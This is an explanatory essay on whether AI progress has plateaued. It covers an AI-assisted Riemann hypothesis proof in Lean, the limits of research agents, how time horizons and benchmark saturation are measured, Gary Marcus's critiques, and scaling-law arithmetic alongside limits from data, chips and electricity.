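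Alpöge mostly directed the work. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered the search towards certain approaches, while Claude proposed and developed arguments. He credits Claude with one important choice, the length of a chain of constructions called theta lifts. International Business Times UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that he acknowledges limited mastery of some of the mathematics. This is his own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude, but the account is unlikely to exaggerate his own part.

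On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a shortened version of the proof with about 76,000 lines. Outsiders who only deleted unused code had removed about 8%. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that Claude wrote all of the new version's code, with people giving direction and advice, and that an ordinary computer can check it in one to two hours. The original took 21 hours to check on a powerful server. The proof took six weeks to find and a day or less to check, which is a good example of the generation-verification gap. This gap also made the shortening possible, because Sernau and Claude could rerun the checkers after every cut to see whether the proof still held.

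Nobody fully understands the proof yet. ITHome reports that no mathematician had read through even the short version. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who also checked the code, is writing an explanation with help from several AI models. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says that his draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Root.cz mentions two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, written largely by AI and not fully reviewed by any independent person. The mathematician Brian Conrad criticized Alpöge for releasing a proof he didn't fully understand, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete proof on the same day as Alpöge, after nearly 12 years of work without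 AI. Conrad considers it credible, but other mathematicians are still checking it.

By the start of December, the evidence for the theorem was about as strong as it can be for a new result, and number theorists had begun to cite the theorem. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (2026), for example, refers to Alpöge's Lean theorems by name. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, says the rules date from "a pre-AI era", and International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to award the prize.

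Few people expected this result so soon. Understanding AI reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Unless "recombine" is defined broadly enough to include proving the Riemann hypothesis, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs can only recombine what is in their training data.

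### Research without a quick check

Results are much less impressive when no program can check whether an answer is right. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected the results of both projects. Another run on one of the projects, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

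A program can check engineering more easily than research. It can confirm that an experiment ran to the end and that the code passes its tests, but it can't as easily confirm that the experiment answers the question or rule out a more mundane explanation for the result. An agent can therefore pass many automated checks while working towards a paper that shouldn't be published.

However, two projects are too few to establish a failure rate, and newer models have replaced both models tested. People who have worked on a question themselves may also be hard to satisfy, so it would help to know how often the same authors would reject a capable graduate student's attempt. The study is good evidence that engineering ability was not enough in these two cases, but it is weak evidence about what agents will be able to do in a year.

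The dispute over an enzyme discovery is about how much Claude contributed. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

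A laboratory test can show whether an enzyme does what its discoverers claim, but not who had the idea. If the Copenhagen group is right, people had decided that this system was worth studying and had gathered much of the evidence before Claude contributed anything. Claude may still have added something important, but to find out how much, someone would need to compare the model's full record of inputs and outputs with the group's dated notes. Until then, the case doesn't show whether a model can choose a promising question in biology by itself.

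### Making more of science checkable

These results may mean that models do well wherever a good verifier exists, and that they will do well in more of science as people build more verifiers. A verifier can filter a model's answers during use and supply rewards for reinforcement learning during training. Making mathematics checkable also takes less work than it did. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project, planned to last several years, to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic says that Claude did it in 11 days in 2026, working mostly by itself. The proof was already known, and most of the 13 million lines of Lean are machine-written and not yet in a form that could go into Mathlib. But if models can translate old proofs this quickly, mathematicians can reasonably demand a Lean version of new ones.

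Solvers and simulators extend the same approach to engineering, though they can check only what they simulate. Biology and medicine are harder because checking a proposal often requires an experiment that takes months. If an experiment costs $10,000 and 1% of a model's proposals succeed, each success costs about $1 million. A better model whose proposals succeed 10% of the time lowers that to $100,000. Better models can therefore still speed up progress, even though slow experiments make it more expensive.

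The other reading is that the important part of research is choosing questions and judging evidence, which more verifiers won't supply. The mathematical successes are compatible with this. Riemann chose the question in 1859, generations of mathematicians established that it mattered, and Alpöge guided the search. Lean can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is interesting, so someone still has to decide which of OpenAI's October results are worth studying. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, in which case a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with a practical task such as planning a wedding.

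That description fits the two case studies reasonably well, but it isn't enough to establish a permanent limit. Checkable work can also involve judgment. Claude's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis came out of a failed attempt at the full proof. Nobody had asked for it, and according to Anthropic, Claude volunteered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Recognizing that this by-product was worth publishing took a small amount of scientific judgment, and Claude judged well.

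Research judgment also leaves evidence that developers could train on. Other laboratories replicate a result or fail to, and a line of research leads to further results or is abandoned. These signals are noisy and take months or years to arrive instead of seconds, so they would support far fewer rounds of training than Lean does. If models depend on them to learn which questions to ask, their research judgment would probably keep improving rather than plateau, but more slowly than their mathematics.

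## What a plateau would be

In a plateau, the rate of improvement falls to near zero and stays there, so slower progress alone isn't enough. To check the claim that AI has plateaued, readers need to know what has supposedly stopped improving, on what scale and since when, because these choices can determine whether a plateau appears at all.

### Five things that can level off

| Quantity | What it measures | How it can level off while the others improve |
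|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | How well a model predicts text | Later training improves a model's answers without improving its predictions of web text |
| Score on one test | The share of a fixed set of questions that a model gets right | The best models run out of questions to improve on |
| Combined capability index | Ability, estimated from many tests | The tests leave out the skills that are improving |
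| Length of task | How long a job a model can complete with a stated probability | Models get better at short questions but still lose track of long jobs |
| Usefulness or economic value | What people gain from using models | Firms adopt models slowly, or a job depends on something models can't do |

The index and the length of task both build on item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the people taking a test and the difficulty of its questions together. In a simple version, if p is the probability of a right answer,

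ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

One more unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. That raises the chance of success from 50% to 73% on a hard question, but only from 90% to 96% on an easier one. An index of ability can therefore rise steadily while the score on an easy test hardly changes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, but its units mean little outside the index. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar unit, the time a software engineer needs for a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

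One model's results can suggest either progress or a plateau, depending on the success rate required. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 set a record time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50% success rate. At 80%, its horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for the models than 2-minute tasks. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

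Usefulness can lag behind all of these. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that the length of real tasks that models complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

### The same progress on different scales

Suppose that each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before. The table shows each model's accuracy on a single step and the number of steps at which its chance of having made no errors falls to one half, assuming that errors are independent.

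| Model | Accuracy on one step | Gain in accuracy | Steps at 50% success | log₂ of that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | | 8 | 3.1 |
| B | 96% | 4 points | 17 | 4.1 |
| C | 98% | 2 points | 34 | 5.1 |
| D | 99% | 1 point | 69 | 6.1 |
| E | 99.5% | 0.5 points | 138 | 7.1 |

The accuracy column looks like a plateau, the number of steps seems to grow faster and faster, and the logarithm of that number rises by the same amount each time. Conversely, a time horizon that grows from 1 hour to 2, 3, 4 and 5 rises steadily on an ordinary scale, but its growth per generation falls from 100% to 25%. Exponential growth has ended, though the time horizon still lengthens by an hour each generation.

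If models stopped improving entirely, their results would be flat on every scale, because each new model would have the same accuracy and the same time horizon as its predecessor. If results level off on only one scale, the scale itself is a likely cause, as when accuracy approaches its limit of 100%.

### Tests that no longer separate models

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest level the benchmark allows. If the scores are close together but well below that level, it calls the benchmark stagnated. Stagnation may reveal a weakness that all the models share, but the benchmark may also be too noisy or have faulty questions. The paper gives SWE-bench Verified as an example, because OpenAI found that many of the programming problems that models often failed had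 tests that rejected correct solutions.

Akhtar and colleagues compare the best model with the fifth best on 60 text benchmarks:

saturation index = exp(−(gap between their scores / standard error of the gap)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap between scores is small compared with the noise. It was at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high, for 29 of the 60 tests. But despite its name, the index doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation. On a test with 1,000 questions, scores of 95% and 93% give an index of 0.89, while scores of 30% and 28% give 0.97, even though models scoring 30% have plenty of room to improve. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a high index needn't mean that models have mastered the task.

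The count of 29 also depends on a choice about noise. To stop very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a 1,000-question test as though it had only about 32 questions, the square root of 1,000. If all 1,000 count, the index for scores of 95% and 93% drops from 0.89 to 0.03. When they checked the effect of this change, the ranking of the tests stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of the tests stayed in the same category.

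More importantly, the index compares models with each other at one moment, not with their predecessors. If five companies' models improved at the same speed, their scores would stay close and the index would stay high. Finding a plateau requires comparing the best score now with the best score a year or two ago. Even after stagnating, scores on a test can start rising again, as they did on ClockBench when the best score within OpenAI's series rose from 15% to 50.6%.

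### Slow years, small models and S-curves

GPT-4 is a hard case for any definition of a plateau that includes a period, because one year was too short to tell a plateau from a gap between major releases. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists METR's data, in which the only state-of-the-art models from March 2023 to May 2024 were versions of GPT-4. An analyst in April 2024 could have said that no model had clearly beaten GPT-4 for a year. But GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Much of that tenfold rise falls in the range where Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty hardly increases, so the improvement was probably smaller than it looks. By February 2026, however, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, well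 outside that range.

Small models can keep improving even when the highest score has almost levelled off. Suppose that the best model of 2024 has 400 billion parameters and scores 80%, and that two years later the best large model scores 82% and one with 8 billion parameters scores 81%. The highest score has risen by only two points, but the size needed to reach 80% has fallen at least fiftyfold. Developers have clearly become better at building models, even though a larger model now gains very little on this test. The small model may also have learned from the outputs of a large one, so its success doesn't show that developers could have done without large models.

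Whether progress appears to have plateaued can also depend on which models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), Zvi grants that the models Anthropic has released could fit an unchanged rate of progress with one sudden step, but says this reading fails once unreleased models are included. If companies hold back their best systems for safety reasons, the public could see a plateau that doesn't exist inside the laboratories.

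Progress can also consist of a run of S-curves, in which each technique improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Ge and colleagues treat a model's ability as the product of two such curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. In general, with k curves,

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

where x is time, α is the spacing between the curves and σ is an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1. Well before any curve levels off, each one grows roughly like eˣ, so their product grows like e^(kx). When one levels off, growth drops to about e^((k−1)x), and after the last one it stops. Total ability can therefore keep rising steadily even though every technique behind it runs out, but only if new techniques keep arriving.

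Ge and colleagues fitted this model to METR's data up to November 2025. They estimated that the base model's ability grew fastest in November 2024 and that reasoning ability would grow fastest in June 2026, with a plateau to follow. They say the plateau follows from the model's design unless there is another breakthrough, and they present it as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a firm forecast.

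Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve, which grew fastest on 6 June 2025. It matched the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But they measured error in the raw length of tasks, whereas METR fits the logarithm. On the raw scale, missing a three-hour horizon by 20 minutes counts 25 times as much as giving GPT-4 a horizon of 8 minutes instead of 4, although the second estimate is wrong by a factor of two. A fit on the raw scale therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

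Later results are a better test. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the point of fastest growth. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of about 3 hours, so the curve should level off below about 6 hours. By May 2026, METR's estimate for the best model was about 16 hours. METR had expanded its set of tasks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

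The two-part forecast is harder to check because METR's public chart ended that month. On a different measure, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Marcus argues against extrapolation in general by pointing out that a baby who doubles its weight in four months won't keep doubling it until college. He is right that exponential growth ends, but people know roughly how much an adult weighs, and nobody knows the equivalent limit for LLMs.

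### Whether the language model itself stalled

Marcus has another answer to charts of rising ability, which is that they measure the wrong thing. In his view, the recent gains came largely from adding symbolic components, meaning ordinary programs that apply explicit rules, and not from better LLMs. His case, mainly from *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, by Marcus, runs like this:

1. LLMs are too erratic for work that has to be exactly right.
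2. When Anthropic needed exact pattern matching in Claude Code, it wrote conventional code. The leaked source includes a central file of 3,167 lines, much of it one large set of if-then rules with 486 branch points.
3. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, and AlphaProof, which proves theorems, also combine neural networks with symbolic methods. An LLM that runs code is using a symbolic method too.
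4. These methods work best in programming and mathematics, where software can verify the results.
5. So Claude Code is better because of its symbolic parts and not because of scaling, and the pure LLM has run out of room.

Marcus's 2022 essay already recommended hybrids of neural networks and symbolic methods, and cited AlphaGo and AlphaFold2 as successes, so he did not invent this position to explain away later progress. He also sees support in a 2026 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which he quotes in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. Altman bet that there is a new architecture to find that would be as big an advance as the transformer was. But someone can expect a better architecture and still think that the present one is improving.

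Defenders can reply that these systems are still language models that developers have trained further. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters of the same network, which still produces its answer one token at a time. Without an outside program, DeepSeek's R1 could count letters that V3 miscounted. Counting 486 branch points also doesn't show how much they contribute. Programmers were already putting GPT-4 into loops with tools in 2023, and those agents often strayed from their tasks.

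Part of the dispute is about what counts as an LLM. A program checks the model's answers during reinforcement learning, so Marcus could count the resulting model as partly symbolic even if it runs without the checker afterward. On that definition, a "pure" LLM is one trained only by pretraining, with or without human ratings. That type of model may have stalled, but it is no longer what companies sell or what most people mean by an LLM.

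Researchers could settle much of the rest by running an old model and a new one on the same tasks, each with and without the new harness. The invented figures below show what results each side should expect.

| Tasks solved out of 100 | Old model alone | Old model, new harness | New model alone | New model, new harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the harness explains the gain | 20 | 65 | 25 | 75 |
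| If training explains the gain | 20 | 30 | 60 | 75 |

Comparing models from different years that had only been pretrained would separate the effect of pretraining from that of reinforcement learning. Companies rarely release such models now, so outsiders would need their help to make the comparison.

Tests where tools help little also provide evidence against a plateau. On the factual-recall test AA-Omniscience, the highest accuracy rose from 39% to 68% in less than a year, even though the questions had become harder. A model can't work out an obscure date by reasoning, so if the models had no search tool, the gain must have come from what they learned in training. That is hard to explain if the network itself has stalled.

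In an interview with CACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, Marcus suggests a suitable test, a "comprehension challenge" in which an AI system watches a new film and explains why the characters acted as they did or why a line is funny. A code interpreter would hardly help with that, so large gains by models without a special harness would be evidence against his account.

### March 2022: deep learning and the wall

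In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 10 March 2022), Marcus wrote that scaling might already be nearing a point of diminishing returns. He cited research from DeepMind and elsewhere in which larger models stopped improving on some measures of truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a Google paper in which bigger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy. In one of his examples, GPT-3 was given a story in which someone added a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and it continued the story with the drinker's death. He also noted that a purely symbolic program had beaten the best deep-learning entry by three to one in a 2021 contest to play the dungeon game NetHack.

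Over the following year, LLMs improved a great deal. METR dates GPT-3.5 to 15 March 2022 and GPT-4 to 14 March 2023, and Lee gives their horizons as about 30 seconds and 4 minutes. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that the essay was about the limits of pure scaling. That reading fits most of the text, but it doesn't justify the suggestion that returns were already running out. Marcus dates the use of conventional programming around models to late 2023, several months after GPT-4 appeared, so by his own account that programming can't explain GPT-4's improvement.

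Other parts of the essay have held up better. Marcus says in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* that it also argued hallucinations would persist and reliability would remain a problem. Within about a year, lawyers were filing citations that ChatGPT had invented. The blogger Scott Alexander answered Marcus's criticisms at the time by pointing out that the models kept getting better. Marcus accepted this as true but incomplete in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. Both were right, because the models still had faults even as they improved.

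### November 2024: Orion

In November 2024 the journalist Amir Efrati and his colleagues reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Their evidence came from people inside the company, and no outsider could test the model. In *An AI rumor you won’t want to miss*, Marcus added an unconfirmed rumour that a second major company had run into the same problem, and said a loss of faith in scaling could cause something like a bank run. Altman replied "There is no wall" that same month.

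OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. That month Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, said the company's experience confirmed what he had predicted for nearly three years. In *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason*, he wrote, "Scaling has run out."

The reports were probably right that a larger pretrained model brought a disappointing improvement. Ge and colleagues, who assumed an S-curve from the start, estimate that the base model's growth was fastest on 21 November 2024. That date fits the reports well, though the assumption makes it weak support. But o1 had already shown another way to improve LLMs, and the record time horizon rose from o1's 40 minutes in December 2024 to nearly five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 about a year later. Altman could therefore claim to have been right about LLMs, and Marcus about pretraining.

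### August 2025: GPT-5

GPT-5 disappointed many people when it came out in August 2025. Wilkins wrote in *Long Way to The Top*, a Futurism article, that progress was "slowing down to a crawl", and cited Marcus's view that AI didn't seem to be getting much better. Wilkins accepted that GPT-5 did better on industry benchmarks but considered them unreliable. Expectations had also been very high. Marcus (2025) recalled in *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking* that Altman had implied GPT-5 might amount to artificial general intelligence.

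That summer, a paper from Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, and found that the models failed once the puzzles became large enough. In CACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating". The programmer Simon Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved, and noted that the models ran out of output tokens on the larger puzzles. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. The failures are evidence of a limit, but a single set of results can't show whether models have stopped improving.

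GPT-5 looked like a small step over the previous model because OpenAI had released o3 only four months earlier. But the horizon had grown from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to about 3 hours with GPT-5 in less than two and a half years, and it reached about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and even the low end is above GPT-5's figure. Marcus himself grants that AI is improving at some things. He objects that success half the time shows little about how reliable a model is, which is a different complaint from saying that progress has become very slow.

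### A failed forecast about radiologists

Optimists have made similar mistakes. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus reported in Nautilus that by 2022 not one radiologist had lost their job to it, and the consensus was that machine learning for radiology was harder than it looked. He wrote as an opponent of Hinton's, but the forecast was public and its deadline had passed.

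Hinton had good evidence that neural networks were improving quickly at reading images, but he used it to draw a conclusion about a whole profession. Marcus points out that radiologists also use a patient's written history, which the image-reading systems mostly ignored. In some studies, later systems have read chest X-rays better than the doctors who used those systems, so the part of the forecast about images has come true there, though after the deadline. High scores on X-rays didn't make radiologists unnecessary, and a disappointing GPT-5 similarly didn't mean that LLMs had stopped improving.

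## Returns to more compute and data

The scaling laws that led companies to build ever larger models have predicted, since OpenAI published its version in 2020, that each improvement would require more compute and data than the one before. They did not predict that Orion and GPT-5 would improve on their predecessors as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, though many people expected this.

### A formula for the loss

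In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of various sizes on various amounts of text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* they fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the average loss per token on text that the model has not trained on.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.
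- A and B set how much loss comes from having too few parameters and too little text.
- a and b are the exponents, which set how fast those two parts shrink.

Their constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. These describe the methods and text of 2022, and developers have since improved both. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so

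L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The table applies the same constants to smaller and larger models. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so each row takes 100 times as much as the row above.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 0.40 | 0.59 | 2.68 | |
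| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.18 | 0.50 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation removes about half as much loss as the previous one. This is as true of small models as of large ones, so diminishing returns alone do not show that models have reached a new limit. A large model whose loss was clearly higher than the formula predicted would be better evidence.

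### Ten billion times the resources

Coveney and Succi base their argument on OpenAI's 2020 formula, which lets the loss fall toward zero. The loss is proportional to 1/N^α, where N is the amount of a resource, so cutting the loss by a factor r takes r^(1/α) times as much of that resource. OpenAI's exponents were about 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for computation. Coveney and Succi generously round these up to 0.1. Halving the loss then takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the resources, and cutting it tenfold takes 10¹⁰, or ten billion, times. With OpenAI's exponent of 0.05 for computation, a tenfold cut takes 10²⁰ times as much computation.

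By comparison, the Monte Carlo method, which physicists use to estimate averages from random samples, has an exponent of 0.5. Cutting its error tenfold takes only 100 times the resources, and physicists already consider that slow. If a training run draws 100 megawatts, a run with ten billion times the computation, on the same chips and in the same time, would draw about six times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

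The arithmetic is right, but it matters only if scientific accuracy requires a tenfold cut in the loss. By the 2022 formula, such a cut is impossible however much compute and data are used, since a tenth of Chinchilla's loss is 0.19 and the floor is 1.69. But a high floor doesn't necessarily mean that a model makes mistakes. A perfect forecaster of a fair die gives each face a probability of 1/6, and so has a loss of ln 6, or 1.79, on every roll. Much of language is similarly unpredictable, because a sentence can be finished in many good ways.

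Conversely, more training can correct a serious error while barely lowering the average loss. In the beam calculation, the model converted units with 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁸. If the calculation is 1,000 tokens long and more training raises the probability of the right exponent from 10% to 90%, the loss on that token falls from 2.3 to 0.1, but the average over the whole calculation falls by only about 0.002.

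Coveney and Succi accept part of this. They call the loss a "pseudo-metric", and note that slight mispredictions often don't matter and that pushing the loss too low can make answers worse. They expect the difference between loss and error to disappear when models do quantitative work, but they offer no evidence for this, and the beam calculation is quantitative work. In the 2022 essay that he quotes in Fortune, Marcus similarly argued against the optimists that the measures which had improved with scale did not capture comprehension. If the loss is a poor guide to what people want from a model, pessimistic forecasts based on it are as doubtful as optimistic ones.

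### The reply about the floor

Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, answer some of their critics. One group had argued that exponents near 0.1 are too low because they come from a formula without a floor. With a floor, as in the 2022 formula, the exponent for size is about 1/3. Succi and colleagues reply that the floor makes matters worse. If the amount of text stays the same, the percentage by which the loss falls for each extra 1% of parameters is

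effective exponent = a × (A/Nᵃ) / L

As a model grows, the part of its loss that depends on parameter count shrinks towards zero, but the total loss can't fall below a fixed minimum. The percentage drop in loss from each further 1% increase in parameters therefore approaches zero. By the constants DeepMind fitted in 2022, giving Chinchilla 1% more parameters and 1% more training text would have lowered its loss by only about 0.04%.

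However, when the loss is mostly floor, a small percentage drop can be a large share of what a model still has to learn. If a forecaster of die rolls improves from a loss of 1.81 to 1.80, the loss falls by only about half a percent, but the forecaster removes more than half of its shortfall. A tenfold cut in the part of the loss above the floor takes about 870 times the parameters and 3,700 times the text, or some three million times the computation. That is still infeasible, so the physicists are right that size alone won't bring a tenfold cut, but it is thousands of times less computation than they calculated.

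Succi and colleagues also appeal to consistency, the rule that a sound numerical method's error should shrink to zero as its resources grow without limit. A language model would meet that standard if its loss approached the true unpredictability of text, but nobody knows whether the minimum loss estimated from fitted scaling curves comes entirely from that unpredictability or partly from a flaw in the method.

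Succi and colleagues argue that the exponent has to be small, using a theory by Sharma and Kaplan. Suppose the data vary in d independent ways, so each example is a point in a d-dimensional space. A model with N parameters can divide that space into about N small cubes of side s, where N = 1/sᵈ. If it approximates a smooth function with a straight-line fit inside each cube, the squared error is proportional to s⁴, and therefore to 1/N^(4/d). They put d at around 100 for LLMs, which gives an exponent of 0.04. The exponent would be even smaller for data that change abruptly, like the speeds in a turbulent fluid.

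But they describe 4/d as a lower bound, so the real exponent could be higher. Under the theory, the exponent also depends on the data, so a model for a narrow subject, where examples vary in fewer ways, could improve much faster with scale than a general one.

Verifiers affect the compute needed to reduce errors more than any plausible scaling exponent does. If a program can recognize a right answer and a model succeeds in half of its independent attempts, three or four more attempts cut the chance of failure about tenfold. Coveney and Succi doubt that agents will escape the problem, because agents are built from LLMs. Their doubt is reasonable for work that nobody can check, but it is a poor reason to rule out scientific accuracy where engineers can check the results.

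### Text, chips and electricity

The supply of human-written text may limit developers sooner than funding does. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the stock of usable public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032. According to the website Data Stewards, Stanford's 2026 AI Index mentions the same dates in its discussion of "peak data".

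Under the 2022 formula, limited training text would add only 0.04 to the loss of a model trained on all 300 trillion tokens, compared with 0.16 for Chinchilla. The model would therefore have learned most of what general web text can teach by the time the text ran out. But this calculation extends the formula far beyond the models DeepMind tested and treats all text as alike. To learn the load limit of a particular bridge, for example, a model needs the document that contains it, however many other tokens it has been trained on.

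Developers can also train models on text written by other models. In late 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic had finished a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and kept it in-house to produce training data and judge answers for the mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* explains why this would make commercial sense. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for the new Sonnet, so a company that can move most of a large model's ability into a smaller one has little reason to sell the large one.

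Coveney and Succi warn that synthetic data can lead to "degenerative AI", in which models trained on model output lose rare cases and accumulate errors. How serious this is depends on how well the data is filtered. A proof checker can discard every invalid proof before training, but nobody has an equally easy way to discard false claims about history or medicine.

Chip supply limits how fast companies can scale up. Earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the last, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less computation for pretraining than GPT-4.5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Continuing the trend would have taken 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Josh You of Epoch AI thinks this would have occupied at least 200,000, and probably more, of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025. The company also needed chips to answer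 users and run experiments. A hundredfold increase every two years requires ten times as much computing power each year, which Josh You calls unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years might be feasible, but it would still require nearly five times as much each year. Transformer concludes that pretraining had paused while companies built data centres and used cheaper ways to improve their models.

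Electricity is a harder limit. According to AI Index figures in Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai*, AI data centres had a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York State needs at peak times. A training run that drew 300 megawatts would need all of that if it were scaled up a hundredfold, unless the chips became more efficient or the run took longer. Local opposition is also growing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

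### The AI100 panel and Sara Hooker

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) assesses the field every five years. In its third report, published on 10 November 2026, a panel of 12 experts chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford credits scaling with the chief advances in generative AI since 2021, but finds that scaling is running into limits on data and computing power (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). Constantin adds that new, high-quality data is in short supply and that the panel considers computation for the leading models too expensive. The panel expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

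The panel calls AI's pace over the past five years unprecedented and says that, if it continues, the next five should be just as surprising. It does not conclude that AI has plateaued. Its separate complaint about money is that AI "is not yet paying its way".

One of the panel's members, the computer scientist Sara Hooker, had already argued against relying on scale. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she says that the amount of computation behind a model is a poor guide to what it can do, because the relationship between the two keeps changing. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or so earlier. For example, Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon, with 180 billion. Engineers can also delete many of a network's parameters after training without much harm, which suggests that large networks learn inefficiently.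 Much of the extra computation goes into learning rare cases, which better-chosen data might teach with less computation.

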